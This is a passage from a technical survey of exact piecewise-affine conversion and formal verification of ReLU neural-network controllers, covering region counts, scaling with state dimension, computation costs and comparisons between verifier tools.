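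The number of inputs then magnifies the effect of the box, through the factor (T·B)^n in the theorem of Hanin and Rolnick.

The last column of the table shows roughly how large this effect is. TaxiNet has as many regions as 749 lines could make, and 749 is 70 percent of its number of neurons. For ACAS Xu, LunarLander and Rejoin, the corresponding figures are 8, 8 and 6 percent. The count scales with this percentage raised to the power n, the number of inputs. At 70 percent, the estimate would be only about 17 times too high with eight inputs. At 8 percent, it would be about 150 times too high with two inputs and hundreds of millions of times too high with eight.

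The gap therefore has two causes. The exponent would widen any gap as n grows, and the networks with five and eight inputs have a much lower percentage to begin with, which the exponent cannot explain. Small boxes are one possible reason for the lower percentage.

Another possibility is that these controllers vary mainly along a few directions in the state space. Nearly parallel boundaries rarely meet inside the box, so they cut it into slabs, and each boundary adds few regions. The ACAS Xu count fits this idea surprisingly well, since 300 lines in a plane can make at most 45,151 regions and the network has 39,835. This five-input network has about as many regions as one would expect from a two-input network of the same size. LunarLander's 734 regions are far fewer than the 8,257 that 128 lines can make in a plane.

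The region counts alone don't show which explanation is correct. LunarLander's 734 regions could come from ten neurons that switch inside the box, or from all 128 if their boundaries seldom crossed. Repeating the count in increasingly large boxes would help, as would reporting how many neurons switch inside each one.

The trend also rests on little evidence. All three controllers with five or more inputs and a known size come from one set of tests, for which no box is stated, and they differ in task, depth and training. Other things being equal, the estimate should be more reliable for a large box than for a small one, whatever the number of inputs.

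### LunarLander and Rejoin

The two controllers with eight inputs provide the closest comparison for the effect of width. Both have two hidden layers, but Rejoin's are four times as wide, with 256 neurons instead of 64. Rejoin has 8,679 times as many regions, while the estimate gives a factor of 4^8 = 65,536. If width accounted for the whole difference, the count would have grown as about w^6.5 instead of w^8.

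RPM converted LunarLander in under four seconds but could not finish Rejoin within an hour. Both have the same number of state variables, so state dimension cannot explain the difference.

But the exponent of 6.5 does not isolate the effect of network width, because the two networks learned different tasks and the boxes are unknown. With eight inputs, small differences between boxes matter a great deal if the count grows with the eighth power of the box's width. A box 22 percent narrower in each direction, relative to the scale of the network's weights, would then account for the whole difference between 65,536 and 8,679. A box about three times as wide would multiply the count by as much as 8,679 with no change in the layers.

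A cleaner test would train controllers of several widths on one task and count their regions in one box. The two networks still show that state-feedback controllers with eight inputs can have from a few hundred to several million regions in the boxes researchers choose.

### The same network with three to ten inputs

Yarbrough and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the number of inputs, although their networks are Lyapunov functions, not controllers. They trained one network for each of eight versions of an epidemic model, with three to ten state variables. Each variable is the level of infection in one group of people, between 0 and 1. Every network has three layers of eight neurons, so only the number of state variables, n, changes. The last column gives R(24, n), the estimate for 24 neurons.

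| State variables (n) | Regions | Estimate R(24, n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 2,325 |
| 4 | 167 | 12,951 |
| 5 | 46 | 55,455 |
| 6 | 256 | 190,051 |
| 7 | 131 | 536,155 |
| 8 | 164 | 1,271,626 |
| 9 | 184 | 2,579,130 |
| 10 | 107 | 4,540,386 |

The estimate rises almost 2,000-fold, but the count shows no upward trend. It is highest at n = 6 and lowest at n = 5. In a separate speed test, a network with the same shape for the six-variable model had 284 regions instead of 256, so the count also varies somewhat between trained networks.

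These networks have fewer regions than usual for reasons that don't apply to controllers. Their first-layer hyperplanes all pass through the resting point, which reduces the number of regions. In another example by Yarbrough and colleagues, a network with two inputs and one layer of eight neurons has 16 regions, the number formed by eight lines through a common point. Eight lines in general position would form 37. In the epidemic model, the resting point is the state with no infections. It lies at a corner of the box, so the box contains only a small part of the pattern of regions around it.

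The task may also be easy. Infection levels cannot be negative, so a weighted sum of them with positive weights is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. A Lyapunov function must also decrease over time, but training may not have needed many pieces for that.

The same tests include neural controllers for a pendulum and a robot arm, but those use tanh, a smooth curve, instead of max(0, z). They have no flat-sided regions with an affine law in each, so exact conversion does not apply and there are no regions to count.

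## Why does conversion stall near six inputs, and when does it go further?

Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of the Rejoin controller at about 6,800 per second on 64 processor cores. Given an estimated number of regions, an engineer can use that speed to estimate the running time and the limit of 2n facets per region to estimate the disk space.

### From regions to days and terabytes

The table below gives calculated, not measured, figures for a controller with n inputs, two layers of 64 neurons (N = 128) and one output. It takes N^n/n! as the number of regions. The disk space assumes that each region has one control law and 2n facets, the highest average that the theorem of Gaines and Bi allows. Each law or facet needs n + 1 numbers of eight bytes, so a region takes 8(n + 1)(2n + 1) bytes. The last column counts only the activation patterns, at one bit per neuron.

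| State variables (n) | Regions (N^n/n!) | Time at 6,800 per second | Disk space for the list | Activation patterns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 | 1 second | 1 MB | 0.1 MB |
| 3 | 349,525 | 51 seconds | 78 MB | 6 MB |
| 4 | 1.1×10^7 | 27 minutes | 4 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 5 | 2.9×10^8 | 12 hours | 150 GB | 5 GB |
| 6 | 6.1×10^9 | 10 days | 4,400 GB | 98 GB |
| 7 | 1.1×10^11 | 190 days | 107,000 GB | 1,800 GB |
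| 8 | 1.8×10^12 | 8 years | 2.2 million GB | 29,000 GB |

Each new state variable multiplies the work by N/(n + 1). This factor is 26 when going from four variables to five and 18 when going from six to seven, so the growth slows a little as n rises. Even so, conversion takes half an hour with four variables, a night with five, a week and a half with six, and half a year with seven. An engineer who tried controllers of this size in order would probably give up at six or seven variables.

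A program that has to store every activation pattern, as RPM does, runs short of memory at about the same point. Yarbrough and colleagues used a computer with up to 128 gigabytes. The patterns for six state variables would just fit, and those for seven would need 14 times as much memory. Hyperlyve doesn't need a complete list, and it can check each region for stability as soon as it finds it. An engineer who needs only the stability result can then discard the region, which leaves time as the main limit.

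The assumed speed seems reasonable up to eight inputs, since Hyperlyve listed between 3,600 and 6,800 regions per second on all four networks with more than 30,000 regions. The estimated number of regions is less certain. It was at least 500,000 times too high for the three controllers with five or eight inputs, and the input box was a likely reason. Gaines and Bi counted regions over the whole state space, so their networks show how good the estimate is without a box. They trained networks with layers of 16 neurons to separate three clusters of points, and the table gives the average counts.

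| Hidden layers of 16 | Regions counted, n = 4 | Estimate, n = 4 | Regions counted, n = 5 | Estimate, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 42,243 | 43,691 | 269,000 | 279,620 |
| Three | 223,000 | 221,184 | 1.78 million | 2.12 million |
| Four | 624,000 | 699,051 | 5.03 million | 8.95 million |

The estimate is within 4 percent for two-layer networks and at worst 1.8 times too high for four-layer ones. These networks are classifiers with at most 64 neurons, so the estimate may be less accurate for large controllers. Still, the match suggests that the waiting times above are realistic for converting a controller everywhere, or in a box large enough to hold most of its regions.

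Gaines and Bi did not finish the search of their eight-input house-price network. They also stopped after 8 million regions on a ten-input network of the same size, the last two layers of an image classifier. By the estimate, they had found about one region in 220,000 of the first network and one in 40 million of the second. They then drew 10,000 points from the training data and, for each point outside the regions already found, computed the region containing it. This takes little compute at any n, because one run of the network gives the activation pattern at a point, however many other regions exist.

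### A faster program or a larger network

The next table gives the largest number of state variables for which N^n/n! regions can be processed in a given time. The last column assumes a program 1,000 times as fast as Hyperlyve. Reaching that speed at Hyperlyve's efficiency would take 64,000 processor cores.

| Hidden neurons (N) | One hour | One day | 30 days | One day, 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
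| 64 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 128 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 256 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 512 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For networks with 128 neurons or more, a thousandfold speed-up lets an engineer handle only one or two more state variables in a day's conversion. Only the smallest network, with N = 64, gains more, because each new variable multiplies the work by less than ten from n = 6 onwards. The speed-up also does not reduce the storage needed. With 128 neurons and seven state variables, the faster program would finish within a day but produce 107,000 gigabytes of data.

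The columns for an hour and a day run from two to six state variables, the range in which people commonly report that conversion works. Conversion stalls near six because networks of ordinary size use up the time and disk space that people are usually willing to use. Nothing in the formulas changes at that number. With 1,024 neurons, conversion stalls at three or four state variables, and with 64 neurons and a month of computing time, it stalls at nine.

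Control engineers had met a similar limit earlier, in explicit model predictive control. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next few time steps, with constraints on the states and actions. If the machine is linear and the cost function quadratic, the solution is a piecewise-affine function of the state, and a computer can work out its regions in advance. Each region is generally a set of states for which the same constraints are at their limits, much as a region of a network is a set of states for which the same neurons are on.

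The number of these regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and constraints, as Fabiani and Goulart (2021) explain in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*. Even at moderate state dimensions, the table of regions can become too large to store or search. A ReLU network can be trained to imitate the controller with relatively few parameters, but converting that network exactly could bring the long table back. Fabiani and Goulart avoid the conversion by solving mixed-integer programs, which are LPs with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Solving these gives the largest difference between the network and the original controller. If that difference is small enough, the system provably settles near its resting point.

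### A walking robot with 17 state variables

The simulated cheetah in Cohan and colleagues' experiments has 17 state variables. If its controller had two layers of 256 neurons, like Rejoin, the estimate would be 512^17/17!, or about 3×10^31 regions. Listing them at 6,800 per second would take about 1.5×10^20 years, ten billion times the age of the universe, so no foreseeable improvement in speed would make it feasible.

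Cohan and colleagues could still count regions along paths because each straight segment of a path is one-dimensional. The exponent in the estimate is therefore 1, regardless of the number of state variables.

The cheetah's controller could be converted in full if the network were small enough. The smallest networks in the same study had 32 neurons, and Cohan and colleagues chose the sizes so that every network could learn its task nearly as well as the best known controllers. A network with 32 neurons has at most 2^32, or 4.3 billion, regions, however many inputs it has. At 6,800 regions per second, converting that many would take about a week. With 64 neurons, R(64, 17) gives 2.1×10^15 regions, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

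Hyperlyve would probably be much slower than this with 17 inputs, because it computes the corners of every region. If the 32 neurons form one layer, the average region has about 25,000 corners. A program that used LPs instead would solve at most 32 LPs per region.

### Few neurons

The 2^N limit explains several of the successes with many inputs. The Lyapunov functions for the epidemic models have 24 neurons, so they can have at most 16.8 million regions, which Hyperlyve could list in about 41 minutes. The functions had a few hundred regions or fewer. For the models with seven to ten state variables, listing the regions and checking stability on each took 3.2 to 3.3 seconds. Narrow first layers similarly limited the number of regions in the image classifiers of Drammis and colleagues.

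The smallest networks of Gaines and Bi show the effect most clearly. One layer of four neurons produced 16 regions with either four or five inputs, because four neurons have only 16 on/off patterns and all of them already occur with four inputs. With two layers of four neurons, adding the fifth input raised the average count only from 73 to 90. With two layers of 16, it multiplied the count by more than six.

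For a controller, the number of state variables matters most when N is much larger than n. Once n approaches N, more inputs add almost no regions, whose number is limited to 2^N. A network with 29 neurons therefore has at most 2^29 regions, which can be enumerated in 22 hours at 6,800 regions per second, for any n at which that speed holds.

### A small input box

What counts in these calculations is the number of neurons that switch somewhere in the box, since the others contribute no boundary. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, give a way to find an upper limit on the number of switching neurons without listing any regions. They work with a ball of radius r around a chosen input:

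1. Run the network at the centre of the ball and record every neuron's sum z.
2. For each first-layer neuron, multiply r by the length of its weight vector. The result is the most that z can change inside the ball. If z at the centre is further from zero than that, the neuron cannot switch.
3. For each later neuron, add up two kinds of possible change. Inputs from neurons that cannot switch follow a known affine formula, so their joint effect has an exact limit. For each input from a neuron that may switch, add its largest possible change times the size of the weight.
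4. Count the neurons that may switch. If there are C of them, the ball contains at most 2^C regions.

For example, in the three-neuron network from the first section, the input (0.5, −0.5) gives sums of −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, and the weight vectors have lengths of about 2.82, 2.01 and 1.00.

| Radius of the ball | Largest change in z₁, z₂, z₃ | Neurons that may switch | Limit (2^C) | Actual regions |
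|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.13, 0.80, 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.41, 1.00, 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The limit is too high in the last row because the two boundaries enter the ball but cross outside it.

An engineer could run this test before starting a conversion. If no more than 29 neurons can switch in the ball, the enumeration will probably finish within a day, whether the network has 30 neurons or 3,000. The formula N^n/n! can't be used to predict this. The test's weakness is in step 3. Once a few first-layer neurons may switch, their uncertainty enters every sum in the second layer, and the possible changes add up from layer to layer as if they all pushed in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues kept their radius small to keep the limit close to the true number.

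Zhu and colleagues trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 4 apart, using images of 36 pixels. As training went on, the region boundaries moved away from the data, and more and more training images had a surrounding ball that lay inside a single region. This may not carry over to controllers, because Cohan and colleagues found a moderate rise in region density along the paths of finished walking controllers. If it did, a controller's most visited states would be the easiest to convert.

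Widening the input box can also quickly make a conversion impractical, because more neurons may switch inside it. In eight dimensions, ten hyperplanes make at most 1,013 regions, compared with 734 in the LunarLander controller. Fifty hyperplanes can make 655 million. If a wider box raised the number of switching neurons in that controller from ten to fifty, the conversion could take more than a day instead of a few seconds, even though the controller and its eight inputs had not changed.

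### Ten voltages and two regions

Logemann and Veith's ten-input controller is an extreme case of a small box. Their study covers exact conversion for high-dimensional inputs and outputs, so its result seems to contradict the stall near six inputs.

Logemann and Veith converted a network that they had trained to keep voltages in the simulated power grid between 0.8 and 1.2 times the nominal value. Without a controller, the voltages eventually left this range and the affected points of the grid shut down. Their program NN2EQCDT tests each branch of the tree with an LP, which is faster than the general logic solver in its earlier version. It adds the bounds of the input box to every LP, so it never grows a branch that lies outside the box.

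The box that produced only two regions spans voltages from about 1.03 to 1.11 times nominal. That is at most a fifth of the permitted range in each of ten dimensions, so the conversion covers at most about one ten-millionth, or (1/5)^10, of the permitted combinations of voltages.

Most of the missing combinations might never occur, because the voltages at the ten points rose and fell almost together. The states the controller encountered therefore lie close to a single line through the ten-dimensional space. But a fault in one part of the grid could break this pattern, and faults are among the situations where an operator would most want a guarantee.

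The controller's output was also nearly constant. Over about a day and a half of simulated time, one of its two settings changed by about 1 percent and the other by less than 0.02 percent. In the region that contains almost all the data, no voltage has a weight larger than 0.019. A function this close to constant needs few pieces, however many inputs it has.

Logemann and Veith do not state the size of the network, so N^n/n! cannot be computed for comparison. They did not reach a limit on the number of inputs, but they write that the method still needs testing on larger input spaces. Their example shows that a network with ten inputs can be converted within a narrow box, but gives no evidence about the full permitted range, which could contain up to ten million times more regions if the density of regions stayed the same.

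### Fewer directions than state variables

A controller can have many state variables and still respond to only a few combinations of them. The relevant number is the rank of the first layer's weight matrix, which is the number of linearly independent weight vectors among its neurons. Serra and colleagues prove that w hyperplanes whose weight matrix has rank k divide the space into at most R(w, k) regions, even if the space has far more than k dimensions.

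Suppose the first layer has rank 3 and the state has 17 variables. The state can then move in 14 independent directions without changing any first-layer sum. The later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so none of their neurons switch along these directions either. Every region therefore extends without limit in all 14 directions, and its shape depends on three numbers computed from the state. The network has exactly as many regions as an equivalent network with three inputs. For N = 128, the estimate is then about 350,000 regions, which Hyperlyve could list in about a minute. The program can work in three dimensions and translate each inequality back to the 17 original variables at the end.

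The three-leaf example in the first section, with two inputs and rank 1, is a tiny case of this.

An engineer can build in a low rank by placing a layer of k plain weighted sums, without the max, before the first ReLU layer. The effective dimension k then replaces n in all the formulas, but the controller can respond only to k combinations of the state variables. One or two combinations might have been enough for the power-grid controller, because its ten voltages moved almost together. A controller that has to coordinate a cheetah's joints would probably need more.

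A narrow first ReLU layer has a similar effect. For a controller with ten inputs, a first layer of four neurons and a second layer of 128, the bound of Serra and colleagues, which accounts for switched-off neurons, gives at most 12.5 million regions. Listing them would take about half an hour. If the same 132 neurons formed two layers of 66, the estimate would be about 4×10^14 regions, which would take about 2,000 years to list. Unlike the plain sums, the narrow layer has the drawback that the controller returns the same action for every state in which all four of the layer's neurons are off.

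Ordinary training rarely produces a first layer with rank below n, but the layer may be close to one with lower rank. The boundaries x₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.1 − 0.01x₁, for example, are nearly parallel lines in the plane. They meet at x₁ = 10, so in a box from −1 to 1 they never cross, and they cut it into three pieces instead of four. This may explain the ACAS Xu network's low count. But the saving depends on the box. In a box from −20 to 20 the boundaries cross, and with many neurons the full exponent n returns. Replacing the weights with a matrix of lower rank would make the saving hold in any box, but it would also change the controller, so a proof about the new one would not cover the original.

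### Replacing a camera image with two numbers

Vincent and Schwager converted the camera-based controller of a taxiing aircraft by treating the aircraft's state, rather than the image, as the input. In their model, only two state variables matter, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. Exact conversion over the pixels looks hopeless, since even a ten by ten image has 100 inputs.

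No simple physical formula gives the image from the state, so one of the three joined networks, the image network, had to learn to approximate the image from the state's two numbers.

The images that the image network can produce form a bent two-dimensional surface inside the space of all images. The combined network has one region for each piece of that surface on which no neuron switches, so the number of regions grows roughly as N², where N now includes the neurons of all three networks. The controller's formula is unchanged, and it still has as many regions over all possible images as before. RPM took 44 hours to list the combined network's regions, which is small compared with the time any enumeration in the space of images would take.

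Vincent and Schwager used the list to find two stable resting points and, around each, a set of starting states from which the modelled aircraft always settles at that point. These results are exact for the combined network, but they hold for the real aircraft only as far as the learned images and motion resemble the real ones. For example, a shadow across the runway could produce an image off the surface, and the proof would not cover the controller's response to it.

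The substitution works for any controller whose inputs depend on fewer underlying variables through an affine function or a ReLU network. If a controller reads the sine and cosine of an angle, writing them in terms of the angle would give the regions curved sides, so the engineer would first have to approximate the two curves with straight pieces.

### Searching only the regions that matter

A search can also go further if it does not need to cover the whole box. RPM normally has to search every region to find all the states that lead into a given target set, because those states could form several separate patches. Vincent and Schwager point out that the states form one connected patch if the target set is connected and the network is a homeomorphism (continuous, with a continuous inverse). The search can then start inside the patch and cross only into regions that touch it.

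A network's list of regions can be used to check whether it has this property. Each region k has a matrix Cₖ in its affine law. The network is a homeomorphism if, for every size from 1 × 1 to n × n, the determinant of the top-left block of Cₖ is nonzero and has the same sign in all regions. Composing homeomorphisms gives another homeomorphism, so it is enough to test a single time step.

Vincent and Schwager ran the test on the one-step model of the van der Pol oscillator. RPM then had to visit only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions in the chain of ten copies to find the states that reach the target in ten steps, which took one minute instead of 16. The closed loop of the taxiing aircraft passed the same test.

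The test applies only to networks with as many outputs as inputs, such as dynamics models and closed loops. A controller usually has fewer outputs than inputs, so many states share the same action and no inverse exists. To use the test, an engineer would first have to connect the controller to a model of the machine, which adds neurons but no state variables.

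## Does a converted controller remain useful when it has many regions?

A list of regions can become too long to use before it becomes too long to compute. How soon this happens depends on what the engineer wants to prove. Some checks process each region once, independently of the others, so their running time grows in proportion to the number of regions. Others follow the system over many time steps or compare every region with a growing collection of polyhedra, and they can take hours for a few hundred regions. Verifiers that never list the regions avoid both problems but have other drawbacks.

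### Proofs with a tree instead of a network

Chang and colleagues measured how much conversion speeds up proofs about two tasks, Mountain Car and the cart and pole. In Mountain Car, the car starts at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.10, and the proof must show that it reaches the hilltop at 0.5 within T time steps. In the cart and pole task, the cart's position and the pole's angle both start between −0.1 and 0, with no velocity, and the proof must show that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright after T steps.

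They posed these questions to a solver in two ways. The one-shot method uses a single formula that combines T copies of the controller and of the machine's equations with the condition that the system misses its goal. If no starting state satisfies the formula, the property holds.

With the smallest Mountain Car controller, which has one hidden neuron, the solver exceeded the time limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for horizons beyond 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it did so beyond 64 steps. For the cart and pole, the solver did not finish beyond ten steps with any of the controllers. Ten steps is a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task.

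The number of leaves cannot explain the failure, because a three-leaf tree is about as simple as a converted controller can be. The tree chooses between two actions at each step, so there are 2^64 conceivable action sequences over 64 steps, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them. The shape of the hill adds to the difficulty because its formula contains a cosine. Chang and colleagues replace the cosine with one straight line above it and another below, so the resulting formula allows a range of next states.

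The second method covers one or two steps at a time, so its formula needs only one or two copies of the controller. It computes a rectangle that contains every state the system can reach in those steps, and starts the next round from that rectangle. The rectangles also contain states the system cannot reach, and this error can build up until the method fails to prove a true property.

With this method, the trees were up to 21 times faster than the networks for Mountain Car over 200 steps, but at most twice as fast for the cart and pole over 25 steps. In both tasks, the speedup grew with the number of hidden layers. The tasks differ in dynamics and horizon as well as in state dimension, so the experiment does not show that the cart and pole's two extra state variables caused its smaller speedup.

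The size of the formulas suggests that they contributed. A network's formula has one either-or clause per hidden neuron, so it grows in proportion to N. A tree's formula describes every leaf, and the number of leaves grows roughly as N^n. The cart-pole controller with two layers of eight neurons has 16 clauses as a network and an estimated 2,500 leaves as a tree. With two layers of 64, it would have 128 clauses or about 11 million leaves, and the leaves would take up some 4 gigabytes for every copy of the controller in the formula. Chang and colleagues tested only small controllers, and their trees never did worse than the networks. For large controllers with four or more inputs, the tree would probably lose its advantage.

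They suggest using the tree only for proofs and running the original network on the machine, so a large tree would not slow down the controller.

### The cost of a longer horizon

The number of regions also grows with the horizon, because T steps of a closed loop made of ReLU networks act like a single network with T times as many neurons. Replacing N with T·N in the estimate N^n/n! multiplies it by T^n:

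| Horizon (T) | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | × 100 | × 10,000 | × 1 million |
| 25 steps | × 625 | × 390,625 | × 2.4×10^8 |
| 200 steps | × 40,000 | × 1.6×10^9 | × 6.4×10^13 |

The estimate is only a rule of thumb, because the theorem behind it does not cover networks that reuse the same weights. It fits the van der Pol model, whose region count rose from 248 to 33,946 over ten steps, but it is far too high for the pendulum with friction after 50 steps.

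An engineer can sometimes avoid exploring most of these regions. For the invertible van der Pol map, RPM explored only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions.

For the taxiing aircraft, whose closed loop has 93,298 regions for a single step, Vincent and Schwager used the one-step list 51 times rather than listing the regions of a 51-step chain. By the rule of thumb, that chain would have about 240 million regions, and listing them at the same speed would take 13 years. They started with a small set of states around each stable resting point and worked backwards. At each step they found the states that lead into the current set.

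The calculation for one region is short. If the target is the polyhedron Ay ≤ b and the region's law is y = Cₖx + dₖ, the states that lead into the target satisfy ACₖx ≤ b − Adₖ, together with the region's own inequalities. But the calculation must be repeated for each pair of region and target polyhedron. The final sets consisted of 13,805 polyhedra, and pairing each with all 93,298 regions would take 1.3 billion calculations for a single step.

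Vincent and Schwager kept the work manageable by exploring only regions connected to the current set, which was enough because the closed loop is invertible. They also merged the polyhedra into as few as possible after each step.

### Ten hours for 217 regions

The motorized pendulum had the fewest regions of Vincent and Schwager's examples, at 217, but it led to a long calculation. They wanted a control invariant set, a set of states from which some choice of torque can always keep the pendulum inside the set. They did not allow the pendulum to pass through its lowest point.

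They passed the list to MPT3, a MATLAB toolbox for piecewise-affine systems. MPT3 starts with all the permitted states, removes those from which no torque leads back into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each round, it has to find the combinations of state and torque in each region that lead into the current set, then eliminate the torque to get a set of states. The calculation took 61 rounds and ten hours.

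The result is a union of 958 polyhedra that form three separate parts. If the pendulum starts in the middle part, the motor is strong enough to keep it from swinging all the way down. If it starts in either of the other two, the motor can hold it on one side of the lowest point but cannot swing it back up.

The direction of such a calculation determines whether its result is guaranteed to be valid if it stops early. MPT3 starts with a set that is too large and shrinks it, so its intermediate sets have no such guarantee. The aircraft calculation starts with a small valid set and enlarges it, so stopping after any of its 51 steps would still have given a correct, though smaller, set of safe starting states.

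### Checks that treat each region once

Finding the resting points of a closed loop takes much less computation. For each region, one solves the small system of equations x = Cₖx + dₖ and checks whether the solution lies inside the region. The resting point is stable if every eigenvalue of Cₖ has magnitude below 1. Vincent and Schwager used this method to find the taxiing aircraft's two stable resting points and an unstable one.

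Proving that the system never leaves a given set can take similarly little computation. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* treats the case where the machine is linear, with next state Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. The next state in region k is then (A + BCₖ)x + Bdₖ, an affine function of x. One LP per region and per side of the set shows whether any state in the set crosses that side in one step. If none does, a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

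For a controller with 6.4 million regions and eight state variables, such as Rejoin, checking a box with 16 sides would require solving about 100 million LPs. If each LP takes a millisecond, the check would take 28 hours on one processor core. The regions can be checked independently, so 64 cores would take about half an hour. The difficulty is finding a suitable set to check.

Searching for a Lyapunov function can be harder than checking one, because its formula must fit together across neighbouring regions. One established method puts all the regions into a single LP. Vincent and Schwager estimate that, for the taxiing aircraft, this LP would need about 400,000 variables, plus a preparatory step that takes more computation than the LP. They report that earlier work tested methods of this kind on systems of around 1,000 regions.

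### Verifiers that never list the regions

Many network verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases only where necessary. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, such a verifier first computes limits on every neuron's z. A neuron whose limits are both positive or both negative needs no split. If the resulting limits on the output prove the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it chooses an undecided neuron and handles its on and off cases separately, with tighter limits in each.

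The three-neuron network from the first section has four regions in the box where both inputs are between −1 and 1. Its output is −2·max(0, z₁) − 2.4·max(0, z₂) + 1.2·max(0, z₃) + 1.4, and in this box z₁ is at most 3.1, z₂ is at most 2.8, and z₃ is between 0.1 and 2.3.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 4.2. The first two terms can only lower the output, so it is at most 1.2·2.3 + 1.4 = 4.16. This proves the property without any split.

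Proving that the output stays above −8 takes more work:

1. The limits on z₁, z₂ and z₃ give a lower limit of −11.4, which is not enough.
2. If the first neuron is off, its term disappears and the lower limit rises to −5.2. This proves the property in two regions at once.
3. If the first neuron is on, the lower limit is −11.16, so the verifier has to split on the second neuron.
4. If the second neuron is off, the lower limit is −4.44. If it is on, the lower limit is −7.24. Both are above −8.

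The proof needs three cases instead of four regions. With a threshold of −12, it would need only one case. The number of cases depends on how close the property comes to failing, while the number of regions depends only on the network and the box. If a large controller satisfies a property by a wide margin, the proof may need only a few cases, even if the controller has too many regions to list. If the margin is small and the limits are loose, a verifier may need very many cases, including some for patterns that no input can produce.

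Verifiers can also split the state space instead of the neurons. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for barrier certificates. The method uses small boxes where the safety condition is close to failing and large boxes elsewhere. It handles much larger networks than logic solvers do and, unlike exact conversion, works for tanh networks.

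### Listing regions against branch and bound

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the two approaches on Lyapunov functions. They ran their program Hyperlyve on 64 CPU cores against α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which placed first and second in the 2026 VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers. Those two programs ran on a graphics processor and treated the Lyapunov network and the machine's dynamics as a single problem. The table gives the time in seconds to confirm a valid Lyapunov function. "Stopped" means the program had not finished after an hour. The region counts are those Yarbrough and colleagues report for networks of the same shape.

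| System | n | Regions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable polynomial system | 2 | 73 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz equations (a convection model) | 3 | 10,868 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | stopped | stopped | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 85 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
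| Epidemic model | 4 | 167 | 15.5 | stopped | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 46 | 139.7 | stopped | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 256 | 21.8 | stopped | 3.4 |
| Epidemic models | 7–10 | 107–184 | stopped | stopped | 3.2–3.3 |

Yarbrough and colleagues attribute Hyperlyve's advantage to the size of the problem each program has to bound. Bounds on the Lyapunov network and the dynamics together quickly become loose over the whole box, which forces many splits. The Lyapunov function's gradient is constant within one region, so Hyperlyve needs bounds only for the dynamics. It computes these for a box around the region, tightens them with small LPs if they are inconclusive, and then halves the box if necessary, so it also uses branch and bound, but on a much easier problem.

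The networks in this comparison suit enumeration because they have few regions. The network for the Lorenz equations has the most regions, and it is the only one that Vibecheck confirmed faster than Hyperlyve did. Hyperlyve had its clearest advantage on the epidemic models, where it had to check at most a few hundred regions.

Hyperlyve listed the regions of the Lyapunov functions, not those of any controller, and treated the tanh controllers of the pendulum and the robot arm as part of the dynamics. An engineer can often choose a small network as a Lyapunov function, but the controller has to be large enough to do its job. The comparison shows that listing the regions of a small Lyapunov network can be worthwhile, but leaves open whether the same is true of a large controller.

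The times also show how long the check in each region can take. If about three seconds of every run are fixed overhead, Hyperlyve spent about 0.8 milliseconds per region on the Lorenz equations and 47 milliseconds on the robot arm, whose dynamics are much more complicated. At those rates, Hyperlyve would take between 83 minutes and three and a half days on a network with as many regions as the Rejoin controller, although it can list that controller's regions in 16 minutes.

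### Searching only part of the list

Some proofs need only a fraction of the regions. A barrier certificate is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. Checking the regions that the edge passes through is enough to prove that the system cannot leave the set. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* presents a search that finds one such region and then moves only to neighbours that the edge also crosses, checking in each that the dynamics do not point out of the set.

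The edge has n − 1 dimensions, so it should cross roughly as many regions as a network of the same size has with one fewer state variable. For 128 neurons and six state variables, that is about 290 million regions instead of 6.1 billion.

Finding a violation can take far less work than proving there is none. On the two ACAS Xu networks where RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, Reluplex and Marabou, two verifiers that split on neurons, took between 0.7 and 4.3 seconds. RPM took about 0.009 seconds per region on the faster computer that Yarbrough and colleagues used, so RPM probably found the violations in the first region or two.

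On the two networks without a violation, RPM's full search took 20 and 32 seconds, compared with 40 and 54 for Marabou and 231 and 366 for Reluplex. This is good evidence that enumeration can be competitive when the input set is small, though Marabou and Reluplex are older than the programs in the Hyperlyve comparison.

The benefit of stopping early depends on how common violations are. If one region in a hundred contains a violation and the search visits regions in random order, it checks about 100 regions on average to find one, whether the controller has ten thousand regions or ten billion. If only one region contains a violation, it checks about half of all the regions on average. A real search spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so it can check fewer or more, depending on where it starts.

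Yarbrough and colleagues saw both situations while training Lyapunov functions. An early attempt for the Lorenz equations failed in 221 regions, and all three programs found a first violation in about two seconds. A late attempt for the robot arm failed in only one region. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds and checked every region in 125 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find it and Vibecheck did not find it within the hour. Hyperlyve usually continues after the first violation because every counterexample helps train the next attempt.

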